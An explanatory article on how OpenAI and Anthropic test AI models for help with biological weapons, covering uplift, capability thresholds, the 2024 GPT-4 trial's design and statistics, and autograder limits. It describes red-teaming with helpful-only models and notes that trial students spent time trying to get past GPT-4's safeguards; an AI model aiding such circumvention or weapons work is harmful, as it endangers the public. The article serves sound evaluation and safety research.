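# Staged evaluations of AI help with biological threats, and what saturated scores can show

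## Why AI models are tested for help with biological weapons

Tests of AI help with biological weapons measure how much an AI model could help someone make or use such a weapon. The models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out long assignments with software tools. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these tests before they release a new model and publish results in a report called a system card. The results help the companies decide what protections the model needs and who may use it.

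Often the model answers a written question about a problem an attacker would face, and a grader compares its answer with what specialists would have written. OpenAI's questions follow five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In other tests, the model works through a technical assignment with many steps, or acts as a research assistant to a volunteer drawing up a plan on paper. OpenAI keeps its tasks and marking schemes private because a good set of them could help attackers.

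These evaluations test abilities that biologists also want. OpenAI writes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that a model that reasons well over biological data or guides laboratory experiments can speed up progress in medicine, and that the same skills can help someone make a weapon. A high score therefore shows that a model is capable but doesn't show how people will use it.

### Wider access and new threats

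OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) distinguishes two ways a model could add to the danger. It could increase access by helping more people learn about existing threats, or increase novelty by helping someone devise an unprecedented one. Access mostly affects how many people could do harm, while novelty mostly affects how bad the worst case could be. Real incidents already support the concern about access. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Google reported in September 2026 that a person had tried to get a complete technical guide to making such weapons from its model Gemini.

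Access is easier to test than invention. The science behind a known threat already exists, so specialists can write down what a correct answer contains and mark the model against it. There is no answer key for a threat that does not yet exist, so testers have to rely on expert opinion or look for inventiveness on a harmless problem. OpenAI began with access in 2024 because models were then best at pulling together existing text. It has since moved toward testing invention as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which the model must develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, with separate marks for accuracy and novelty.

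### Uplift

Uplift, the measure that matters for access, is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they already had. If people with only the internet average 5 out of 10 on a planning task, and people with the internet and the model average 6, the uplift is 1 point, whatever the model would score by itself.

A comparison group is necessary because the internet already holds much relevant information. By 2024 several groups had shown that language models could produce text about biological threats. As OpenAI pointed out, this did not show that the models made such information easier to get. Without a comparison group, a model that recites a textbook looks as dangerous as one that solves a problem the textbook leaves open.

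Testers measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's formal threshold uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its 2024 study used the internet as it was then. Experts who rate Anthropic's models give a score of zero to help that goes no further than textbooks or a simple web search. The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a model, because help that every rival product also gives counts in full against a 2021 baseline but would hardly count against one that includes those rivals.

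Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which it documented in September 2026, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while users who did not carried the errors forward. A model can help experts a good deal while misleading beginners, so uplift measured in one group is a poor guide to uplift in the other.

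### Four kinds of evidence

A static test is a fixed set of questions and answers. It is easy to repeat and lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's. For written answers, specialists write a rubric that lists the points an answer must contain and the marks for each. Rubrics can be strict. In those that the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote for OpenAI's 2024 study, anyone who missed a preliminary step got no marks for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. Marking by hand is slow, so developers also use an autograder, a language model that applies the rubric. In 2024 OpenAI used one only as a third check, after two human experts.

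A percentage score means little without a comparison, which is usually an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. For one task in modelling biological sequences, Anthropic compares its models with 57 leading participants in the American job market for machine learning in biology.

Refusals can also distort a score. Developers train released models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal can look the same in the results as an inability to answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives a clear example. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to organizations it approves, has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%. Astra refused 29.2%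 and scored 63.3%. Because the weights are identical, the 15-point gap reflects what OpenAI lets each version answer, not a difference in knowledge.

Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down, is harder to measure with static tests. The 2024 graders scored it separately, though a detail that someone can write into a rubric is arguably no longer wholly tacit. OpenAI also objected to relying on fixed questions, because a person using the model can rephrase, follow up and correct its mistakes, and may get more help from it than fixed questions would reveal.

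In an agentic test, the model works through many steps with tools such as code or web search. The argument for this format is that making a weapon also takes many steps. Anthropic describes the processes it studies as skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks, so a single good answer is weak evidence of real help. Turner quotes a recent example in which the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, with benign organisms in place of dangerous ones.

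In expert red teaming, specialists try to develop a harmful scenario with the model's help and then rate the results. Anthropic has them score uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert might offer), and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. This method can assess open-ended work that has no answer key, but the ratings can vary widely. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a 0. With only three raters, we can't tell whether the difference came from uneven help by the model or inconsistent judgement by the raters.

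Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Some participants get the model, others get only the existing resources, and graders compare the work without knowing who had the model. Such trials are expensive and often small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes one in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. With a comparison group of three, one unusually good or bad participant can change the result substantially. Anthropic may skip trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because it considers the result unlikely to change its assessment.

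### The thresholds that the tests inform

Both companies have said in advance what they will do if the evidence looks bad. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as a conditional commitment to require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the levels High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would allow, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes people with no training. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to the gravest class of agents recognized by the US Centers for Disease Control.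 It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It is concerned with harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The category also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

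These definitions date from April 2025 and may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain a new model's classification.

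Anthropic's two thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. A model meets CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. With such a model, Anthropic says, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new agent from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May, and the September system card uses the revised definition.

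High and CB-1 are nearly interchangeable for many purposes, but unlike High, CB-1 covers deployment as well as creation and has no baseline year. Critical and CB-2 differ more. Critical includes a model that does the work by itself, a case absent from CB-2. CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist, so a model that only makes an expert team much faster can fall short of it. Anthropic applied this distinction in June 2026, when it judged that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons but did not meet CB-2.

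None of the four definitions specifies how much help is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, observes that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it there. OpenAI does set numbers for particular tests, such as an indicative threshold of 80% for High on the test given to Rosalind and Astra, but that threshold doesn't show what share of novices could succeed with a model's help.

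### Every test is a stand-in

To settle whether an AI model helps novices build biological weapons, researchers would have to give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and count how many in each group produce a working weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run, and large biological attacks are too rare to supply the missing data. Testers instead measure performance on related tasks and argue that these are similar enough to building a weapon to indicate the risk.

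Each substitute leaves something out. A written plan does not test laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its study did not test whether anyone could physically build one. Laboratories and sensitive materials remain hard to get, although OpenAI does not regard that barrier as absolute. Work with benign organisms leaves out what is specific to dangerous ones. Some exercises replace the harmful goal with a beneficial one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spend 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. That is decent evidence that the model narrowed a gap in expertise on that problem, but applying it to weapons requires assuming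 that the gap there is of the same kind.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which its models had helped with work that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists. The company banned their accounts but could not say that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It regarded the cases as evidence of what the models can do, but said they could not show that anyone would ever use that capability to develop a weapon.

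## The five stages and the 2024 trial with GPT-4

Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI used the five stages in a trial that OpenAI published on 31 January 2024. The trial compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Models have improved so much since then that the result is no guide to the risk today. The trial still matters because OpenAI used the same five stages in later tests, and because researchers still disagree about how to interpret results like this one.

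### What each stage covers

Ideation means choosing a threat, which includes knowing what people have tried before and judging whether an idea could work. Acquisition means getting materials and equipment. Magnification means producing enough of the agent, and formulation means putting it into a form that stays stable until someone uses it. Release means planning how to spread it among the people the attacker wants to harm.

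The division into five stages is a convention, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, drew up a similar list with six steps in December 2024. The Forum merged magnification and formulation into one step called build. It added design, which covers new or enhanced agents, and amplify, which covers ways of making an attack's effects worse. OpenAI's list had no design step, which fits a trial that dealt only with known threats.

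OpenAI gave two reasons for splitting the path into separate tasks. A narrow request has correct answers, so specialists can write an objective rubric for it, which would be hard for an open-ended exercise in building a weapon. Separate tasks also let evaluators score each stage, so they can see when a model helps people plan production but doesn't help with release, a difference that a single overall grade would hide.

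In a trial that the research organization RAND published the same month, by contrast, teams could pursue their goal in any way they liked. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this freedom made the findings easier to generalize, but it also meant that RAND needed many experts to assess 15 very different plans. With narrow tasks, one or two people could mark the work of 100 participants.

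Each of OpenAI's five tasks concerned a different agent and a different process, so even a participant who answered all five perfectly would not have a complete plan for any one weapon. That was a sensible precaution, but it weakened the trial as evidence about the whole path. A decision at one stage normally limits the options at the next, and participants never had to work within limits set by their earlier choices. They could therefore do well on all five tasks without being able to make the stages fit together.

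Using a different agent for each task also makes it hard to compare the stages. If GPT-4 helped more with formulation than with release, the cause could be the stage itself or the agent and process Gryphon picked for it. Walsh objected that the trial used a single scenario, which might not represent others. It used five, but only one per stage, so the objection applies to every stage.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave each participant an agent and a target and asked for one continuous plan covering everything from acquisition to deployment. Specialists scored each part as if all the earlier parts had succeeded, so a mistake in production did not lower the score for deployment. They then estimated separately how likely the whole plan was to work. This design requires participants to write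 out complete attack plans, which OpenAI was trying to avoid.

### What the five stages leave out

The trial's largest omission is physical skill, because participants only wrote answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes help with knowledge from help that lets people succeed at laboratory work, and describes the gap between the two as large, especially for people without relevant expertise. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the laboratory skills and access to materials needed for an attack.

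Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, is. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If they are right, written tests measure more of the danger than critics of those tests think. But this example involves chemistry, and working with living agents may require different skills, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

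OpenAI's tasks also had no budget or risk of arrest. Gupta and colleagues limited their biological planners to $7,500, and asked specialists in terrorism, intelligence and law enforcement how likely the authorities were to stop the plot at each step. They found that a model's effect on the science of a plan often differed from its effect on the practical side. A test that covers only the science could therefore miss some of a model's help.

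The stages also assume that somebody wants to carry out an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled epidemics started by lone attackers, with separate terms for intent and the chance of being caught. Righetti estimated that about 20% of people with a PhD in laboratory biology could synthesize a virus, but that only about 0.3 in a million would try to in a given year. These are rough personal estimates, but they show how much of the risk depends on intent, which no stage score can measure.

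The last big limitation is that OpenAI tested people working alone. It justified this by saying that individuals have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, though it acknowledged that groups have carried out attacks too. Team members can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, with or without a model. Walsh reported that researchers in the RAND trial, which used small teams, concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

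### How OpenAI ran the trial

The trial had 100 participants: 50 experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, defined as people who had taken at least one university-level course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet alone.

Experts used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, which answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version, which could refuse them. OpenAI restricted the helpful-only version to experts for security reasons, and they worked in a monitored facility without their phones. All participants were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

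Participants with a model were also trained to use it, for example by asking it to show its reasoning, and were told what mistakes it was likely to make. They could use it as much or as little as they liked, and a few ignored it while a few others relied on it alone. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to GPT-4, which is smaller than the effect of using it well if some people didn't use it when it would have helped. OpenAI chose this design because a real attacker might also underrate the model.

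Each participant did all five tasks in random order. People may get better at searching, or at using a model, as a session goes on. If everyone had done release last, this practice could have raised the release scores. Random order spreads the effect across all the stages. Participants had five hours, and nearly all finished. The median time was just over three hours in both cohorts.

### How the graders marked the answers

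OpenAI used five measures. Accuracy was how fully an answer included the key steps. Completeness covered the details needed to carry out those steps, including tacit knowledge. Innovation covered new approaches, including ones the rubric's writers had not foreseen. Graders scored all three from 1 to 10. The other two measures were the time each task took and the participant's rating of its difficulty, also from 1 to 10.

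A virologist at Gryphon with more than ten years' experience in assessing scientific threats marked the answers, and a second expert confirmed the marks. Neither could see who had used a model, so they could not deliberately favor one group, although they may still have guessed when an answer was long and neatly organized. Confirming marks is a weaker check than marking independently, because the second expert starts from the first one's score.

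The accuracy rubric used gated marking, so a participant who missed an early step also got no credit for later ones. Suppose one part of a task has four steps worth 2 points each. Someone who finds only the first two gets 4 points, but someone who misses the first and finds the other three gets 0, the same as someone who wrote nothing. The gate applied only within each part of a task, so a failure at acquisition did not affect the score for magnification.

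OpenAI justified the rule by saying that failure at a basic step would prevent success at the steps after it. That is a good reason if the score is meant to show whether an answer would work exactly as written. Walsh pointed out that the rule makes a participant with one early error look much like one who knows nothing. An attacker whose first attempt failed could look for the mistake and try again, so the participant with one error would be far closer to success.

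Gating also affects measured uplift. In the example above, a model that supplies the missing first step raises the score from 0 to 8, while one that supplies only a missing last step raises it from 6 to 8. Each model contributed one step, but the first appears to have helped four times as much. Jumps like these probably also spread the scores out, which makes a real difference harder to detect in groups of 25.

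According to Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Gryphon had been working with AI developers since February 2023 on red teaming, tests and controlled experiments. The firm wrote the tasks and rubrics for OpenAI's trial, trained the participants and marked their answers, and Casagrande was one of the trial's authors. Peppin and colleagues found that Gryphon had taken part in three of the four early studies they compared. Agreement among those studies is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams of specialists had designed them.

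### What the trial found

People with a model did slightly better on average, and the experts gained more than the students.

| Measure | Experts with a model | Students with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 10) | 0.88 higher | 0.25 higher |
| Completeness (out of 10) | 0.82 higher | 0.41 higher |
| Innovation (out of 10) | No upward trend | No upward trend |
| Time per task | No saving | No saving |
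| Self-rated difficulty (out of 10) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The trial can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two cohorts had different versions of the model. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed that students spent a lot of time trying to get past the safeguards. The students' gain of 0.25 may therefore understate GPT-4's capabilities, and the experts' gain of 0.88 may be more than the public could have got from the model.

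The students were also unusual, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had expected. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet. The model may have closed a gap in expertise, or the gap may have been small to begin with. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

Some of the gain in completeness may reflect a difference in note-taking, as OpenAI acknowledged. Language models write at length and include many details, whereas people who search the web don't always write down everything they find, even when they think it important. The same problem affects accuracy to a lesser degree, since a grader can't give credit for a step that a participant knew but left out.

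An average can also hide a model helping a few people go from nearly succeeding to succeeding, which would worry a biosecurity specialist more than a model raising everyone's score from 2 to 3. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. It treated 8 as the threshold for concern, although only a 10 meant successful completion. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with a model than without one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were of little use because few people scored that high on anything except ideation.

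On the formulation task, one of 25 experts reached the line without a model, and four of 25 reached it with one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, noted that this made success four times as likely and thought it deserved serious follow-up. It did, but the evidence is weak because so few experts succeeded. If the model had made no difference and the five successful experts had landed in the two groups by chance, at least four of them would have been in the model group about 17% of the time.

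### Why the result was not significant, and could have been

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, task and cohort. The test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter in the individual scores. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the model made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

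When a study runs many tests, some will be significant by chance. OpenAI's trial used five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. If the model gave no help and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold would be about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value had to be below 0.001 to count as significant. None of OpenAI's differences was significant after the correction. There were also no significant differences under the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the ranking of the scores.

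In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction for multiple comparisons. To see how this can happen, suppose that people with a model score 0.9 points higher on each of five tasks, and that each gap has a standard error of 0.6, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move the result. Each gap is then 1.5 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.07, so none is significant even before any correction.

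When each person's scores are averaged over the five tasks, the gap is still 0.9, but the standard error falls because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. How far it falls depends on how strongly a person's scores on different tasks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25, it falls to about 0.38, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.01. That is well below the limit of 0.05 for a single test, but above the limit of 0.001 for one of 50 tests.

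### The dispute over the correction

Soon after the trial came out, Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis. Bonferroni corrections are useful, he wrote, when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one looks interesting. This trial had an obvious question from the start, whether access to a model makes people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have answered it. In his view, OpenAI had, probably by accident, hidden a real effect by applying the correction.

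Marcus also pointed out that nine of ten comparisons went in the same direction, and that among the experts the model group did better on all five tasks. He compared the experts' five results to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which happens 1 time in 32. This overstates the evidence because coin tosses are independent, whereas the same 25 experts with a model did all five tasks. If that group happened to include a few unusually capable people, all five scores would rise together.

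The correction also has a good case behind it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unadjusted multiple comparisons among the threats to a sound trial, along with the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. OpenAI had five measures and had not chosen one as the main test. If it had announced a significant rise in total accuracy and played down innovation, time and difficulty, critics could have accused it of picking the measure that worked. But the guidelines also list low statistical power, meaning too few participants to detect an effect of plausible size, and the trial had that problem too.

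By a rough calculation, a trial with 25 people in each group and a single one-sided test at 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of one person's score from the average. At a threshold of 0.001, the effect has to be about 1.1 standard deviations. Even 0.7 is close to what social scientists usually call a large effect. OpenAI itself wrote that the trial could detect only very large effects.

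Marcus was right about the main question, I think most statisticians would agree, 

because a trial with one central hypothesis should have one central test. His own remedy was a larger trial of experts with a single test, registered in advance. That would also have answered the worry about picking a favorable measure afterwards. But a significant result would have shown only that the gain was probably real. Whether 0.88 points out of 10 brings anyone closer to a weapon is a separate question, and no p-value can settle it.

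### Which mistake costs more

OpenAI had its own doubts about statistical significance. The usual methods guard against false positives, such as reporting a medical or psychological effect that doesn't exist. In a safety test, a false positive may lead a company to add safeguards it didn't need, while a false negative may lead it to release a model that helps someone make a weapon. OpenAI wanted the trial to act as a tripwire, which would be of little use if it often missed real risks.

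Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warned in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They asked researchers to report effect sizes, along with p-values with and without the correction. They also wanted trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If that effect were half a standard deviation, a trial would need nearly 90 people in each group, while OpenAI's had 25 in each.

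Every participant in these trials learns something about biological threats, so larger or repeated trials give that knowledge to more people. OpenAI limited the number of participants partly for this reason and partly to save money and time. Testing only one or two main outcomes would add some statistical power without adding participants, and is probably the easiest improvement.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommended equivalence tests for results that are not significant. An ordinary test checks whether there is enough evidence of a difference, while an equivalence test checks whether there is enough evidence that any difference is too small to matter, using a limit the researchers set beforehand. If the limit had been 0.5 points, the trial could not have shown that GPT-4 was harmless by that standard, because the experts' average gain was 0.88. Adding participants would not have changed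 this if the average stayed the same.

The limit is hard to choose. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested a fivefold improvement in performance as an example of an effect worth planning for. On a 10-point scale, no group that starts above 2 could improve that much, so under a limit of this kind the trial could almost never have given cause for concern. Under a limit of 0.5 points, any competent reference tool might give cause for concern. OpenAI said it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain.

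### How people read the result

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, left out the second point. It told readers that the model was no more risky than an online search and called the finding a welcome antidote to alarmism. The trial did not show that GPT-4 adds no risk, because with 25 people in each group it could have missed a real difference.

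Some of the press was more suspicious. Semafor quoted a Gizmodo piece suggesting that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. The cautious wording has outlasted both reactions. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still describes the trial as finding at most a mild and non-significant uplift. That is correct, but readers who don't know about the footnote on total accuracy will probably find it more reassuring than they should.

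Several limits that OpenAI listed suggest that the trial understated how much GPT-4 could help a determined attacker. The model could not use its usual tools to browse the web or analyze data. Participants had five hours, while an attacker might have months. However, 98 of the 100 participants finished, which suggests that time was not the main constraint on these tasks. OpenAI also could not be sure that its questions captured everything important about each stage.

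Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had anticipated, yet biological attacks have remained rare. OpenAI took this as a sign that a lack of laboratory access and expertise is more likely than a lack of information to hold attackers back. If so, even a large gain on written tasks might have changed the risk only a little in 2024, as long as those other barriers stayed in place.

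OpenAI repeated the approach later that year for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It again worked with Gryphon on questions and rubrics covering the five stages, and randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which does not refuse requests. This time novices could also get the helpful-only version, which removed one of the main obstacles to comparing them with the experts. OpenAI also ran automated tests, including one on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

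## Machine-graded questions on each stage

A trial with 100 people takes too long to repeat for every new model. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, reported on a test that needed no participants (OpenAI, 2024). A model wrote free-form answers to what OpenAI calls the long-form biorisk questions, which cover the five stages, and a second model graded the answers.

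Developers can also run an automatic test much more often. By April 2025, when it released its o3 model, OpenAI was running such tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, with a final round on the version it meant to release. Automatic tests also don't require participants to learn about biological threats. The 2024 trial was kept small partly because its participants would.

Unlike the trial, the new test has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. OpenAI wrote that the o1 models often achieved "significant uplifts over GPT-4o", but this meant only that they scored higher than that older model.

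### How the marking works

OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, its partner in the 2024 trial. The questions cover planning, laboratory procedures and tacit knowledge. A "pre-mitigation" version of o1-preview, an early o1 model, graded the answers. This version lacked the safety training of the public one. OpenAI didn't explain that choice, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests might well decline to grade such answers.

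OpenAI then compared the autograder's marks with those of one "trusted biosecurity expert" and used the expert's feedback to adjust the rubric and the autograder.

OpenAI described the same autograder in its cards of February, April and August 2025. Keeping it fixed was sensible because otherwise a higher score could have come from more lenient grading rather than better answers. But by August, an early reasoning model was grading GPT-5's answers. A weaker model can probably check whether an answer contains the points on a list. It is more likely to misgrade a strong answer that uses a valid approach the rubric's writers didn't think of, and such mistakes would make the best models look worse than they are.

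### What can go wrong with an autograder

OpenAI said it had validated the autograder but gave no rate of agreement with the expert. It has published such figures for other automatic graders. The o1 card reports 92% accuracy for a model that looked for deception in o1's reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports 75% agreement between people and a model that checked factual claims.

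Even a high rate of agreement between grader and expert can mislead if most answers miss most of the rubric's points. Suppose the expert finds 20% of the points in a batch of answers. A useless grader that marked every point as missing would agree with the expert 80% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If grader and expert each find 20% of the points and agree on 90% of all points, chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is decent but much less impressive than 90% agreement sounds.

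Relying on one expert is also a weakness. Specialists can disagree sharply, as the three chemists who rated Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did, and a check against one expert can't show whether a second would have given the same marks. The check may also be circular, because OpenAI changed the grader in response to the expert's comments. Agreement on the answers that prompted those comments would overstate how well the grader marks new ones. A fairer check would use answers that didn't influence the changes, and OpenAI did not mention one.

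Human graders can be wrong when they disagree with an automatic grader. When OpenAI looked into disagreements over factual claims in its GPT-5 tests, it found that the automatic grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. The answer key can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a test of facts about people in which the model lost marks for correct answers because the key was out of date. Neither test was about biology, but a rubric for a fast-moving science can also go out of date.

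Small marking errors matter most when scores are low. If a grader gives credit for 10% of the points an answer lacks and overlooks 10% of those it contains, a model that deserves 60% gets 58%, but one that deserves 14% gets about 21%, because its answers have more missing points to credit by mistake. The gap between the two models shrinks from 46 percentage points to about 37. OpenAI rightly describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more attempts might bring out more, but a generous grader can still push a score above what the answer deserves.

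Another problem in December 2024 was that o1-preview graded its own answers and those of the models most closely related to it. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble what it would have written. OpenAI also had people compare some answers, which partly checks for such bias.

### Scores by stage

OpenAI published the score for each stage in charts, and its written descriptions are much less exact. The table gives what OpenAI wrote about versions of each model without refusals.

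| Model | Date of card | Acquisition, magnification, formulation and release | Ideation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, o1-preview and o1-mini | December 2024 | Performed well, often far above GPT-4o | Performed poorly |
| Deep research, without browsing | February 2025 | Above 20% on each | Above 20% |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Above 20% on each | Above 20% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | Able to combine information at every stage; no figure | The same; no figure |

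The o1 models' weakness at ideation is odd because people had most often earned top marks on that stage in the 2024 trial. OpenAI offered no explanation. The models may have been bad at judging which ideas were workable. The rubric may have required particular examples and reasons, giving little credit to defensible answers that used different examples. The ideation question may also have changed since the trial. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without seeing the questions.

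If "poorly" meant below 20%, models soon did better. OpenAI built deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, on an early version of o3. OpenAI reported that the version without safety training scored above 20% on every stage, even with browsing turned off. The released version refused, and scored 0% on all four physical stages.

OpenAI often turned browsing off because a model that looks up the answer to a test gets a high score without showing that it can solve the problem. This worry is strongest for published tests, and OpenAI had never published the long-form questions. An attacker using a model would also look things up. The score without browsing is a good measure of what the model knows and can work out, but it may underestimate the help a user would get from the full product if it did not refuse.

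Also in February 2025, OpenAI first noted that the test was reaching "a point of saturation". It repeated the remark in April for o3 and o4-mini, whose helpful-only versions again scored above 20% on each stage. A score of 20% normally leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the remark can't simply mean that the models were close to the maximum score. But 20% is only a minimum. A model could score 25% on one stage and 90% on another, so readers who take 20% as the models' typical score will underrate them.

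(Anyone looking for the o3 results on the web may be confused by their date. OpenAI's web copy of the card is dated 1 March 2024, but the card applies the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and dates from that month.)

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI wrote that the helpful-only version seemed able to combine information relevant to biological risk across all five stages, almost the same words it had used for o3. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology, as it had treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested the model separately and found it broadly similar to o3 in capability, so a large jump on the five stages would have been surprising.

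OpenAI calculated the margins of error in its 2025 cards by resampling a model's repeated attempts at each question while treating the set of questions as fixed. It acknowledged that this can make the margins too narrow for small sets. Suppose a stage has five questions, and a model passes them 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of the time, for an average of 30%. With 100 attempts at each question, the standard error from chance variation between attempts is less than 2 percentage points. The standard error for estimating how the model would do on other questions about the same stage is about 13 points, because the average depends so much on which five questions the test includes.

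OpenAI has not said how many long-form questions there are. In the o1 card, it referred to "the four physical success biothreat information questions" and listed four stages, which could mean one question per stage, as in the 2024 trial. If so, the stage scores have the same weakness as the trial's, and running the model more times would not fix it.

### How experts compared o1 with other experts

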